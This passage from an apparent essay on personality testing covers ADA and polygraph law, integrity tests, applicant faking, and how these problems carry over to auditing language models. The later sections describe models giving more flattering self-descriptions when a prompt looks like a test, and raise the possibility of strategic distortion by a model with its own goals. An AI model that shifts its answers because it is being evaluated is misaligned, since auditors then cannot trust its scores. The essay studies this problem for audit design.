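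The danger of the job explains much of the difference between the two results. People may die if a firefighter panics, so a city has a stronger reason than a shop to ask applicants intrusive questions. But that reason doesn't show that a test works, and a fire department still needs evidence that its questions identify the applicants who would panic.

### The timing rule for medical examinations

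The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) limits medical examinations according to the stage of employment. *Use of the MMPI in Employee Screening for Promotions Violates the ADA* (2006), a case summary in a psychiatric journal, describes these stages.

| Stage | What the employer may do |
|---|---|
| Before a job offer | Ask whether the applicant can perform the job's tasks, but not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination |
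| After an offer, before work starts | Require a medical examination, if all new employees take it and the results stay confidential |
| During employment | Require a medical examination only if it is job-related and consistent with business necessity |

An employer may make its offer conditional on the results of the examination. If it then uses those results to exclude someone because of a disability, it must show that its reason is job-related and necessary.

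Ritzert's *The ADA and Personality Testing* quotes a federal court in Florida on the purpose of this sequence. Applicants can first show that they are qualified without anyone considering a disability. An employer who rejects them after the examination must then give a job-related reason and try to accommodate the disability. If the employer held the examination alongside the interview, a rejected applicant would find it hard to tell which one led to the decision.

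The rule matters for personality tests because employers mostly use them early, as a cheap way to narrow a large pool of applicants. If a test counts as medical, the employer can't give it until after making an offer, and by then most of the savings are gone.

The EEOC considers seven factors in deciding whether a test is medical:

- whether a health professional gives the test
- whether a health professional interprets it
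- whether its design is meant to reveal an impairment of physical or mental health
- whether it is invasive
- whether it measures how well someone performs a task, or the body's response to performing it
- whether people normally take it in a medical setting
- whether it involves medical equipment.

One factor may be enough to make a test medical. In the agency's hypothetical examples, a test that shows only whether an applicant is likely to lie is not medical, but one that helps to identify excessive anxiety or depression is. A test that clinicians routinely use for diagnosis can be medical even if the employer says it is interested only in applicants' tastes and habits, for example when a psychologist interprets the results.

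### Karraker and the limits of non-clinical scoring

The last example closely resembles the facts of the Seventh Circuit's *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center, Inc.* (2005). Steven, Michael and Christopher Karraker worked for a chain that rents furniture and appliances with an option to buy. Employees who wanted promotion had to take nine tests of mathematics, language, interests and personality, including 502 items from the MMPI. The company scored the tests together and refused to consider anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations", so the MMPI alone could disqualify someone from promotion. All three brothers exceeded the limit and sued on behalf of employees at 106 Illinois stores.

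Both sides agreed to treat the MMPI as if Rent-A-Center had given it before a job offer. The company could also have argued that the test was job-related and necessary, but it wanted a ruling that the ADA did not regulate the test at all. The judges therefore never considered whether the test predicted performance as a manager.

Rent-A-Center based its defence on how it scored the answers. A clinical psychologist testified that clinicians score the MMPI with one protocol, while employers can use a vocational protocol that focuses on personality traits. Rent-A-Center used the vocational protocol, and no psychologist interpreted the results. The company argued that the depression scale picked up only ordinary low mood, such as that of someone who had lost his keys that morning. The court asked why a company would refuse to promote people because they felt sad on the day of the test. It reasoned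 that either the MMPI was a very poor predictor of management potential or it measured more than a passing mood.

The psychologist also said that a high score on the paranoia scale does not diagnose any disorder. The court accepted this but said that someone with paranoid personality disorder would probably score high and lose the promotion. Both points can be true. Suppose 3 percent of employees have the disorder, and 80 percent of them score above the cut-off, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Only about one high scorer in five would have the disorder, so a high score would be a poor way to diagnose it. But employees with the disorder would still be eight times as likely as other employees to lose the promotion. Using the vocational protocol did not help Rent-A-Center, because the court thought the test would have a similar effect however the company scored it.

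The court held that the MMPI was a medical examination because its designers intended it, at least in part, to reveal mental illness, and because using it hurt the prospects of people with mental disabilities. The trial court later ordered the company to remove the results from its premises and stop considering them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

#### How other courts have differed

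Gonzales-Frisbie explains in *Personality Tests in Jeopardy* that earlier courts looked mainly at who gave a test and in what setting. In Thompson v. Borg-Warner (1996), a federal court in California considered a 100-statement survey for security guards that covered alienation, trustworthiness and attitudes to drugs. According to its materials, the survey would identify applicants with behaviour problems or emotional instability. The court ruled that it was not medical, because nobody had shown that these traits were disabilities or would help to identify one.

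The Florida court that explained the timing rule reached the opposite result the same year, in Barnes v. Cochran. A psychologist carried out an evaluation described in the records as clinical, read the applicant's medical files and asked about specific disorders. The applicant disclosed flashbacks, blackouts and hallucinations. The evaluation was plainly medical, and the court ruled that the employer could not require it before making an offer, even for a law enforcement job.

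The ruling most at odds with Karraker is Miller v. City of Springfield (1998), from the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit. Robin Miller, who had been a police officer in Texas for ten years, applied to a Missouri force that gave the MMPI-2 before making offers. The city rejected her for "above-normal depression" on the test. The court ruled against her, reasoning briefly that psychological screening of police recruits is job-related and necessary. Ritzert objects that this is the standard for excluding someone after an offer, and that Congress banned medical examinations before an offer regardless of their relevance. The text of the statute supports him. A city that needs stable officers can still give the MMPI-2 after a conditional offer. The court also held that Miller could not sue because she had no disability, but some other appeals courts do not require plaintiffs to have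 one.

Gonzales-Frisbie argues that Karraker eliminated the distinction between evaluating personality and diagnosing illness, and advises employers to look for other methods. That probably overstates the ruling, because the court relied on the MMPI's design as well as its effect. A Big Five neuroticism scale may well disadvantage people with depression, but its developers did not design it to detect illness. A separate part of the ADA still prohibits employers from using tests that screen out people with disabilities, unless the tests are job-related and necessary. Evidence of validity would matter in a case under that provision, although it did not in Karraker.

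The timing rule does not depend on comparing groups' pass rates, so the recent federal campaign against adverse-impact liability does not directly affect it. The EEOC invoked the rule against Target in the 2015 settlement, which dealt mainly with adverse impact. MPR News' *Target Corp. to pay $2.8M discrimination settlement* (2015) reports that the agency said an assessment by psychologists amounted to a medical examination before a job offer.

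The hiring stage at issue in a complaint can also limit what an agency may investigate. On June 3, 2026, a court refused to enforce EEOC subpoenas for a test vendor's pre-offer questions because the complaint concerned a psychological interview after an offer. Pryor and Alfheim (2026), in *When Pre-Employment Assessments Trigger EEOC Scrutiny*, note that the complaint remains active.

### From the polygraph to the integrity test

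Congress went further with lie detectors and restricted the instrument itself. A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and sweating while someone answers questions, and an examiner uses the recordings to infer whether the person is lying. FindLaw cites an estimate of four million tests a year before the ban, 70 to 80 percent of them for hiring. In 1983 Congress's research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, reported that research did not establish the polygraph's validity for screening employees. Critics also objected that applicants had to submit to intrusive questioning or give up their chance at the job.

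The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 prohibits most private employers from requiring or even requesting a lie-detector test. It has several exceptions:

- Federal, state and local governments may test their own employees and applicants, and federal agencies may test some contractors' staff in national security work.
- Certain security firms may test applicants for guard jobs, and companies that make or distribute controlled drugs may test applicants who would have access to them.
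- An employer investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the property and the employer has a reasonable suspicion. It needs other evidence as well before it can dismiss the employee over the result.

The polygraph ban's exceptions for jobs that involve national security or dangerous drugs suggest that Congress was concerned about more than inaccuracy, since mistakes do the most harm in those jobs. Congress may also have wanted to protect ordinary workers from an unpleasant and coercive procedure, and thought that security sometimes outweighed this.

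The Act defines a lie detector as a mechanical or electrical device, so it does not cover questions on paper. Employers turned to written integrity tests, which aim to predict theft and other misconduct. FindLaw reports that by 1990 an estimated 6,000 organisations were administering as many as 5 million of these tests a year. In overt integrity tests, applicants answer direct questions about theft, such as "Do you believe you are too honest to steal at work?", and are often asked to admit past offences. Other integrity tests resemble ordinary personality inventories and combine traits such as conscientiousness and reliability into one score.

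#### The 1990 report and the publishers' reply

The Office of Technology Assessment reviewed integrity tests in *The Use of Integrity Tests for Pre-Employment Screening* (1990) and concluded that existing research neither clearly supported nor clearly refuted the claim that the tests predict dishonest behaviour. Test publishers had carried out much of the research, and few studies used detected theft as the outcome.

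Validating a test against actual theft is difficult because employers never catch many of the people who steal. Researchers therefore used weaker evidence, including supervisors' ratings of dishonesty, anonymous admissions and confessions during polygraph examinations. A candid person may admit theft both on the test and in a later survey, which produces a correlation even if less candid colleagues steal just as much. Researchers who relied on polygraph confessions were using the polygraph to validate the tests that had replaced it.

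Because detected theft is rare, employers may also reject many honest people. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would steal, and a test fails 60 percent of them but only 20 percent of the others. It would fail 30 future thieves and 190 honest applicants, so about 86 percent of the people rejected would not have stolen. An employer with plenty of applicants may accept that error rate, but the honest applicants it rejects have reason to resent being labeled dishonest.

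Defenders of the tests replied quickly. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990) wrote in *Integrity Testing* that leading experts had found the report scientifically flawed and full of unsubstantiated assertions, but they welcomed other parts of it, including its findings that employers had no better alternative and that the tests were fair to protected groups. Jones had a commercial interest, since he worked for London House, which published one of the leading tests. But the publishers also had independent support. According to *Integrity Tests and Law*, the most extensive appraisal of the time, by researchers at the University of Iowa, found that the tests predicted job performance, theft, absenteeism and disciplinary problems.

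Publishers also pointed to results in shops. FindLaw describes a group of convenience stores whose losses from theft fell by half in the 18 months after they began using an integrity test. There were no similar stores for comparison, so the fall could also reflect new locks or closer supervision. Another study compared supermarkets that used integrity tests with matched supermarkets that did not, and workers at those using the tests reported less theft by their colleagues. That is better evidence, although it depends on what employees noticed and were willing to report.

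Later research supported some of the agency's doubts. The Iowa team had estimated a corrected correlation of .41 with supervisors' ratings of performance. In 2012 Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled 104 studies that met stricter standards and found a correlation of .15. Studies by test publishers averaged .27, compared with .12 for studies by other researchers. For misconduct, the correlation was .42 when employees reported their own behaviour but only .15 when researchers used company records. Integrity tests therefore seem to have some predictive value, but much less than the early figures suggested.

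#### Written lie detectors in Massachusetts

Some states' lie-detector laws also cover tests that don't use a machine. Rhode Island lets employers use written integrity tests, but not as the primary basis of a decision. Massachusetts prohibits any test used to help detect deception or to give "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty of an individual", according to HR Dive. Applicants have recently used the Massachusetts law to challenge online assessments. In 2024, the pharmacy chain CVS settled one such case over video interviews that applicants said used artificial intelligence.

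Judges have since disagreed about how much an applicant must allege. In October 2025, a federal judge dismissed a claim over JPMorgan's AI screening tool because the applicant had not adequately alleged that the bank used it for lie detection (Bloomberg Law, *JPMorgan Scores Dismissal of Job Seeker’s AI Lie Detector Claims*, 2025). In February 2026, another judge dismissed a case against AT&T in which the applicant had relied on an instruction to answer honestly (Manganis, *AT&T Wins Toss Of Job-Seeker's 'Lie Detector' Claims*, 2026).

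Two weeks later, a federal judge allowed a claim to proceed against Amazon, which had told applicants that it used "mechanisms to detect suspicious test behavior and responses", including attempts to fabricate answers. These early rulings concern the purpose of the tools, so an employer may face more legal risk for advertising that it can detect lies than for using a method that fails to detect them.

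### The complaints against Aon and Criteria

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which had supported Soroka's privacy claim, is now challenging newer assessments. In late 2023 it filed discrimination charges with the EEOC on behalf of an autistic applicant against the consulting firm Aon and an employer that used Aon's tests. In May 2024 it asked the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, to investigate Aon. The ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) focuses on ADEPT-15, an inventory that scores 15 traits. For each pair of statements, applicants choose the one they agree with more and indicate how strongly they agree. They cannot skip a pair, and an algorithm selects each new pair based on their earlier answers.

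The ACLU alleges that ADEPT-15 closely tracks characteristics of autism, depression and anxiety, most of which have little to do with most jobs. The ACLU compares the test's statements with two questionnaires that clinicians use to screen for autism, the Autism Spectrum Quotient (AQ) and the RAADS-R.

| ADEPT-15 statement, according to the ACLU | Statement from an autism questionnaire |
|---|---|
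| "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face" | "It is very difficult for me to understand when someone is embarrassed or jealous" (RAADS-R) |
| "I tend to avoid large groups of people" | "I like to be by myself as much as I can" (RAADS-R) |
| "I do better when things are consistent and predictable" | "I prefer to do things the same way over and over again" (AQ) |

The applicant supplied some of the ADEPT-15 wording from memory, so it may not be exact. The test's resemblance to autism questionnaires makes it plausible that autistic applicants get different scores, but only data on their results could show how large any difference is and how many of them lose jobs because of it. The resemblance also does not prove that ADEPT-15 is a medical examination, since questionnaires about sociability and routine will overlap with autism questionnaires whatever their purpose.

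Aon told Legal Dive that the design and use of its assessments follow industry best practice and legal, professional and EEOC guidelines, and that clients combine them with other screening. In its marketing, the company had also cited a case study in which candidates who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to other candidates. That result could hide a large effect on autistic applicants, because the category also includes people with back pain or hearing loss, and many applicants never report a disability. In the *Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025), a rejected applicant named Jones makes similar allegations about disability and race.

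On October 6, 2026, the ACLU filed a complaint with California's Civil Rights Department against another vendor, Criteria Corporation. Criteria's Emotify test asks applicants to match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU (2026) alleges that Emotify closely mirrors diagnostic tests for autism and so probably counts as a medical or psychological examination, which neither the ADA nor California law allows before a conditional offer. Criteria Corp (2020) described Emotify at its North American launch as scientifically robust and as a way to select candidates by emotional intelligence. The company appears not to have answered the complaint publicly.

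The allegation against Criteria would extend Karraker from the MMPI, which Hathaway and McKinley built for psychiatric patients, to Emotify, which Criteria sells to employers. The ACLU's best argument is that clinicians use a very similar task, identifying emotions from photographs of people's eyes, when they assess autism. If a task helps to identify a disability in a clinic, it may do so in hiring too, whatever the vendor calls it. Criteria could answer, as Borg-Warner did, that the skill varies among all applicants and a low score doesn't identify a condition.

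### Which objections could apply to an AI system

If an objection to a test would remain even if the test were perfectly accurate, its purpose is to protect the person taking it. The ban on medical examinations before a job offer is one example, since a more accurate test for mental illness would expose more applicants. A language model that answers the MMPI has no medical history to disclose, no faith to keep private and no livelihood to lose. Applying the ADA's rule to a model would also defeat the purpose of an audit, which is to find hidden faults. Auditors should look for these before release, whereas the ADA makes employers wait until after an offer to look for impairments.

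An employer must keep an employee's medical results confidential, but an auditor has no such reason to withhold a model's answers, and publishing them would let other researchers check the scoring.

The objections about accuracy do apply to AI audits. Soroka required a link between the questions and the job, and an audit would similarly need a link between the items and the behaviour that concerns the auditor. Target tried its test on successful guards, but an auditor who tests only well-behaved models cannot show that the scores would identify a badly behaved one. Rent-A-Center tried to treat a clinical scale as a measure of ordinary personality. An auditor who likewise reports a model's paranoia score as "caution" needs separate evidence that the score measures caution.

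The ACLU's complaint about Aon's marketing raises a further objection that also applies to AI audits. A vendor who promises more than its evidence supports misleads the buyer, whether the buyer is choosing a sales assistant or a chatbot. Publishers of integrity tests report different results from other researchers, which suggests that buyers of AI audits should ask who carried out the validation study and whether anyone without a stake in the product has repeated it.

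## Faking and other distortions in test answers

Even a test with no intrusive questions can produce a misleading score, because the employer depends on what applicants say about themselves. Psychologists speak of response distortion when something other than the trait shapes the answers. It takes several forms:

- **Deliberate faking.** The respondent knows the accurate answer and gives a more flattering one, such as an applicant who often misses deadlines but rates "Am always prepared" as very accurate.
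- **Social desirability.** The respondent leans towards answers that other people approve of, perhaps without noticing. Many people sincerely remember their conduct as better than it was.
- **Acquiescence.** The respondent tends to agree with statements whatever they say.
- **Sensitivity to format.** The answers change with the instructions, the labels on the options or the wording, although the question means the same.

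A single score does not show which of these affected the answers. In a discussion among former journal editors published by Morgeson and colleagues, Robert Dipboye suspected that outright lying was a small part of the problem. When he gave students the standard inventories, many asked what "things" meant in "I worry about things". He also pointed out that someone who agrees with "I am a leader" may be describing an honest ambition.

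### How far people shift their scores

Researchers measure how much people can fake by asking them to answer an inventory honestly and then again as if they badly wanted a job. Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Deniz Ones pooled such experiments in 1999 and found that average scores rose by about 0.9 standard deviations on conscientiousness and emotional stability, and by about 0.5 on extraversion and agreeableness.

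Real applicants seem to fake less. In 2006, Scott Birkeland and colleagues pooled studies comparing applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored about 0.45 SD higher on conscientiousness and emotional stability, and less than 0.2 SD higher on the other three traits. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the groups. Michael Campion, another of the former editors, found a similar pattern in a review of 112 articles. Nearly all of the 39 studies on the subject found that people can distort their scores, but only 7 of 14 clearly found that applicants scored higher than others.

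Whether faking matters depends on what the employer wants to know. Campion counted eight studies in which faking affected a test's validity and ten in which it did not. His colleague John Hollenbeck doubted even the eight studies that found an effect, arguing that faking mostly raises everyone's score and leaves the order of applicants much the same.

A small amount of faking can barely lower a test's validity and still change who gets hired. Suppose 10 percent of applicants raise their scores by one standard deviation, the rest answer honestly, and the fakers are otherwise typical. A validity of .20 would fall only to about .19. But if the employer hires the top half of scorers, the fakers get 16 percent of the jobs, and if it hires the top 5 percent, they get about 40 percent. Campion described a client with a very selective hiring process in which 5 percent of candidates had perfect scores.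 The client worried less about validity than about the honest people those candidates displaced.

### The 2007 exchange

The editors met in 2004 to discuss faking, but several of them decided it was a side issue. Kevin Murphy said the real problem was low validity. The most optimistic estimate he had heard was that all five traits together explained about 15 percent of the variation in job performance, and he thought that was too high. Campion's summary of 12 meta-analyses put the median validity of personality scales at .10 before corrections and .18 after them, compared with .20 and .40 for cognitive tests. The panel recommended keeping the interest in personality but looking for alternatives to self-report, such as asking coworkers.

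Two replies appeared in the same journal that year. Ones, Dilchert, Viswesvaran and Judge defended personality testing, citing dozens of meta-analyses. They argued that critics should consider what several traits predict together, scales that combine traits for a particular purpose, such as integrity tests, and outcomes beyond overall performance. They saw little evidence that applicants' distortion ruined the tests' validity.

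Tett and Christiansen objected to averaging across jobs, because a trait that helps in one job can hurt in another. If agreeableness correlated .20 with performance in half of all jobs and −.20 in the other half, the average would be zero, even though the trait predicted performance in every job. They wanted employers to analyse a job before choosing which traits to test. They conceded more about faking than Ones and her colleagues did, accepting that it lowers validity but arguing that scores still reflect the trait enough to be useful.

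Morgeson, Campion and colleagues (2007), in *Are We Getting Fooled Again?*, answered both replies and continued to stress the tests' limitations. Part of the dispute was about how to measure validity. The defenders relied on corrected correlations and combinations of traits, while the critics relied on the raw validity of a published test as an employer would use it.

Later research partly supported both sides. Sackett and colleagues' lower estimate for conscientiousness supports the critics' view that earlier figures were too high. The better results for scales about behaviour at work support Tett and Christiansen's advice to fit the test to the job, advice that Neal Schmitt, one of the critics, had also given. Tett and Christiansen probably had the better position on faking too, because Loy and colleagues found lower validities in high-stakes settings.

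#### Is faking a useful skill?

Murphy and Hollenbeck also suggested that an applicant who can't work out which answers an employer wants to hear, or won't give them, may lack a social skill the job requires. Hollenbeck's example was an employee at Disney, who has to appear cheerful every day. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, reject this argument because it changes what the score means. If high scores partly reflect skill at guessing what the employer wants, the employer can no longer read them as a measure of conscientiousness, even if they still predict sales. An employer who wants that skill could test for it directly.

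### Lie scales, corrections and forced choice

A lie scale consists of statements about virtues that almost nobody has without exception. The Marlowe–Crowne Social Desirability Scale, from 1960, includes "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", an item quoted in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). Agreeing with one such statement proves nothing, but a person who agrees with many is probably exaggerating. The tester can then discard the results, interview the applicant or adjust the other scores. On older versions of the MMPI, for example, scorers add a fraction of the score on a defensiveness scale called K to the scores on several clinical scales.

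Adjusting scores for faking does little to improve how well they predict performance. Suppose an inventory correlates .20 with performance and .30 with a lie scale, and the lie scale is unrelated to performance. Removing everything the inventory shares with the lie scale raises its correlation with performance to .20 ÷ √(1 − .30²), or .21. Schmitt and Fred Oswald found much the same when they simulated a wide range of realistic cases. Lie scales also sometimes penalise honest applicants, because some people really do admit their mistakes. Campion said he would struggle to explain to a candidate why agreeing with such an item was bad.

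Schmitt and Campion preferred bogus items, which nobody can truthfully endorse. An employer hiring programmers could ask about experience with a programming language that does not exist. An applicant who claims several such skills is either lying or not reading the questions, and the employer can defend the rejection in both cases. The method works for skills and knowledge, but Dipboye noted that it is hard to write an obviously false item about someone's preferences or feelings.

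Forced-choice tests are designed to prevent faking rather than detect it. The applicant has to choose between two statements that sound equally good, such as "I keep my promises" and "I stay calm under pressure". Choosing the first raises the score for conscientiousness relative to the score for emotional stability, so the applicant cannot claim every virtue at once. Aon's ADEPT-15 uses a version of this format.

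The format creates a scoring problem. If each choice gives one point to one trait, everyone gets the same total, and a high score on one trait forces a lower score on another. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. They show which of a person's traits are stronger, but they are nearly useless for comparing applicants, because someone high on all five traits can get the same scores as someone low on all five. Newer scoring methods based on item response theory largely avoid this problem. They estimate how attractive each statement is to people at different trait levels, then use each person's pattern of choices to estimate their trait scores on a common scale.

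Hollenbeck and his colleagues tried forced choice in selecting MBA students. They paired each conscientiousness item with an item on another trait that people endorsed equally often. The average conscientiousness score fell by about half a standard deviation and the variance rose by almost 50 percent, as one would expect if the format made faking harder. But the scores predicted students' grades no better than before. Forced choice does not make a weak predictor strong, but meta-analyses have since found that it reduces faking, and an employer may want that for fairness alone.

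### Language models and desirable answers

Language models also describe themselves more favorably when a prompt looks like a personality test. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They put between 1 and 20 items in each prompt and started a new session for every batch. A prompt with 20 items is much easier to recognize as a personality test than a prompt with one.

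When GPT-4 answered test items in batches of twenty instead of one at a time, its average conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Across the five traits, the shift averaged 1.2 human standard deviations (SDs), more than people's scores shift when researchers tell them to fake. With batches of ten, the shift from single-item scores was 0.98 SD for Llama 3 and 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, but only 0.18 for the older Llama 2.

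Larger batches change more than the prompt's apparent purpose, such as its length, but two further results suggest that recognising the test matters. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. When told that the questions came from a Big Five survey, GPT-4 shifted its answers to single items about as much as it did in batches of five.

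The models are now old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with the classic instructed-faking design. Each model played 50 invented characters whose Big Five scores the researchers set in advance. It answered as each character twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression.

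On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to fake produced a statistically significant shift towards the desirable end in all 45 combinations of model and trait. The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements into 30 forced-choice pairs, each made up of statements that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated as similarly desirable. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant, though some models' scores still shifted noticeably. However, the forced-choice scores usually matched the characters' assigned traits less closely than the rating-scale scores did, perhaps partly because the models gave 30 answers instead of 60.

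Forced choice therefore limits faking in models much as it does in people. But Okada and colleagues could check accuracy only because they had written the characters. An auditor who tests a model without an assigned character has no correct profile to compare with the scores. It is also unclear which of GPT-4's two conscientiousness scores would be accurate.

### Agreement with both halves of a contradiction

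Test designers use reverse-keyed items to detect acquiescence. For example, the IPIP conscientiousness scale includes "Am always prepared" and the reverse-keyed "Shirk my duties", each rated from 1 to 5. The trait score for these two items is the average of their ratings after the scorer reverses the second. The response bias in the table is the average of the raw ratings minus 3, the midpoint of the scale.

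| Respondent | "Am always prepared" | "Shirk my duties" | Trait score | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 5 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Middling on both | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| Disagrees with everything | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The last three respondents all score 3, but only the second described someone moderately conscientious. The third claims both to be always prepared and to shirk duties, and averaging the two answers hides this contradiction behind an ordinary-looking score. If the test had contained only the first item, the third respondent would have scored a perfect 5.

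Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this reasoning to 56 instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow instructions. Ten were commercial systems, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and 46 had publicly available weights. The models answered a 300-item Big Five inventory, with each item in a new conversation, and 24 measures of risk-taking. The researchers compared the results with existing data from 20,993 people for the inventory and 1,507 for the risk measures.

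For each trait, they correlated respondents' average raw ratings on normally keyed items with their averages on reverse-keyed items. The correlation is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who rate "Am always prepared" highly tend to rate "Shirk my duties" low. It is positive if they differ mainly in their tendency to pick one end of the scale. The correlations ranged from −.69 to −.82 among people and from +.61 to +.81 among models.

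Under the study's statistical model, response bias accounts for a share of the differences between respondents equal to (1 + r) ÷ 2, where r is this correlation. For neuroticism, r was −.82 among people and +.68 among models, so the shares were 9 and 84 percent. Across the five traits, the share was 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation.

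These percentages measure how much of the difference between models is due to bias, not how much of any one model's score is. If all 56 models were equally conscientious, even a small bias would explain every systematic difference between them. But the bias was not small. The study's index, which averages the size of the bias across measures, was 0.48 for models with public weights and 0.23 for commercial ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. More capable models were less biased, but ten commercial systems are too few to show how far that trend goes.

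Response bias can also make a bad measure look reliable. On scales where all or nearly all items pointed in the same direction, the models' answers had a Cronbach's alpha of .85 to .96, which testers would normally consider excellent. On balanced scales, consistency was around zero. Across 29 measures, the correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items and the consistency of the models' answers was −.95, compared with −.41 for people. The measures included tasks such as choosing between gambles, where a model that favours the option labelled B can appear to like risk. Replacing questionnaires with such tasks will therefore not help unless the risky option is labelled A about as often as B.

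This bias is not strictly acquiescence, because some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement. It also differs from social desirability. A model that gives approved answers agrees with "Am always prepared" and disagrees with "Shirk my duties", so it looks exactly like the conscientious respondent in the table. Reverse-keyed items cannot expose social desirability. When Salecha and colleagues reversed every item, GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 to 0.54 SD but did not disappear. An auditor would need both balanced keying and desirability matching, because they solve different problems.

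### Changes to the prompt that should not matter

A person who takes a test sees one set of instructions, but an auditor can put the same question to a model in thousands of ways. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices of wording and format matter in 13 small models with public weights, of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used five versions each of the task instruction, the test item and the answer labels, drawn mainly from published research. The labels, for example, were 1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, or x1 to x5. They also used five versions of the description of the character the model was to play, which they reworded themselves. With five different characters, this gave 3,125 prompts for each item.

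For each prompt, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave to every answer on a five-point scale. Two prompts with the same meaning typically produced answers half a point to one point apart on the Big Five Inventory. In most models, changing the instructions or the answer labels shifted the answers more than paraphrasing the item or the character description did.

The researchers also compared the effect of these supposedly irrelevant changes with the effect of switching to a different character. For most models and most items, the irrelevant changes accounted for over half of the variation that the two sources explained. Half is a low threshold, because the comparison sets four kinds of irrelevant change against one change of character. If all five had mattered equally, the irrelevant share would have been 80 percent. The characters may also have differed little on the traits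 in question, and the study had no human comparison group. It tested no large commercial models, so it doesn't show how an audit of one would turn out. But a test score that moves by half a point when the labels change from numbers to letters could easily cross a cut-off, and an auditor can detect this with little effort by running the test in several formats.

### Published test items

Popular inventories are on the web, where developers collect much of the text they use to train models, so a model may answer from what it has learned about the test. Researchers call this problem contamination. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in 21 models, using four inventories that cover personality, values, moral views and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

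In the first test, models received the name of an inventory and an item number and had to produce the item. Their answers had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real wording, no better than the 0.32 that a generic definition of the trait achieves. GPT-5 reached 0.56. It also filled in the missing keyword in 79 percent of items, against an average of 39 percent across models. So most of the models could not reproduce items well from their numbers, but GPT-5, the strongest, reproduced a good deal of the wording.

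The models were much better at identifying which trait an item measures, with an average accuracy score of 0.94 out of 1. Han and colleagues count this as contamination, but the evidence is weak, since anyone who understands English can tell that "is talkative" concerns extraversion. The most worrying result for an auditor came from asking models to produce a particular score. GPT-5 missed the target by 0.1 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7. This does not show that models aim for particular scores unprompted.

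Writing new items would deal with memorised wording but probably not with the shift towards desirable answers, because the approved answer to a new item about keeping promises, for example, would still be obvious. Salecha and colleagues found about the same shift when they paraphrased the questionnaire.

### Whether a missing motive matters

Applicants fake answers to get a job, but a language model can produce the same pattern without a motive. Developers commonly train models on people's judgments of which answers are better, and people tend to prefer polite, calm and helpful replies. This training could make agreeable self-descriptions more likely. A model with goals of its own might distort its answers strategically, but none of these studies tested for that.

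The difference between lying and being mistaken matters little in deciding whether to trust a score. An employer who hires a careless worker because of an inflated score suffers the same loss either way, and an auditor who approves an aggressive chatbot because its answers indicated kindness is in a similar position.

The difference matters more when the auditor chooses a remedy. A warning that the test detects lies may restrain an applicant who fears being caught, but in a model's prompt it is just more text, which may move the answers in either direction. Dipboye's proposal to win applicants' trust by explaining what the test measures could backfire with a model, since telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality test made its answers more flattering. On a lie scale, a claim to always admit mistakes counts as a sign of faking, but a chatbot that apologises whenever a user corrects it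 might make that claim accurately.

The cause of a distortion also affects whether it lasts. An applicant can stop pretending once hired, but training that makes a model describe itself as patient might also make it patient with users, and then the flattering answer would be correct. Only observing the model in use can show whether it has. The part of GPT-4's score that appeared only when the prompt resembled a test is the least likely to carry over to ordinary use.

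A developer who wants the model approved also has a motive much like the applicant's. The developer could train the model on published items, pick an inventory whose items mostly point in a favourable direction, or report only the prompt format that gave the best result. Meyer and colleagues found that models' profiles shifted with the choice of normally keyed or reverse-keyed items, so a developer could obtain a better profile without changing the model. The auditor should therefore choose the items and formats, keep them from the developer until testing is over, and publish the results for every format.

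## Whether human questionnaires measure language models

An auditor who balances the items, varies the format and keeps the questions secret still has to show that the scores mean something. For a language model, this involves two claims: that the questionnaire measures the same construct in the model as in people, and that the scores match what the model does in other tasks. The second claim can be true without the first, since a score might predict rude replies even if it doesn't measure agreeableness as psychologists understand it.

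### What counts as a respondent

Psychologists validate an inventory on hundreds of people, and most of their statistics describe how those people differ from one another. Researchers who test language models have to decide what takes the place of the people. They have used three kinds of sample:

- different models, each answering in its default state
- personas, where one model answers many times and the prompt gives it a different character each time
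- repeated runs of one model with no character assigned, where answers vary because of random word choice or small changes in settings.

Testing personas rather than models without a persona can greatly change a reliability figure. Suppose personas' true scores on a five-point conscientiousness scale have an SD of 1.0, because they include both careful and careless characters, while the true scores of models answering without a persona have an SD of only 0.2. Irrelevant changes to the prompt add error with an SD of 0.4 in both cases.

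| What the sample consists of | SD of true scores | SD of error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas played by one model | 1.0 | 0.4 | .86 |
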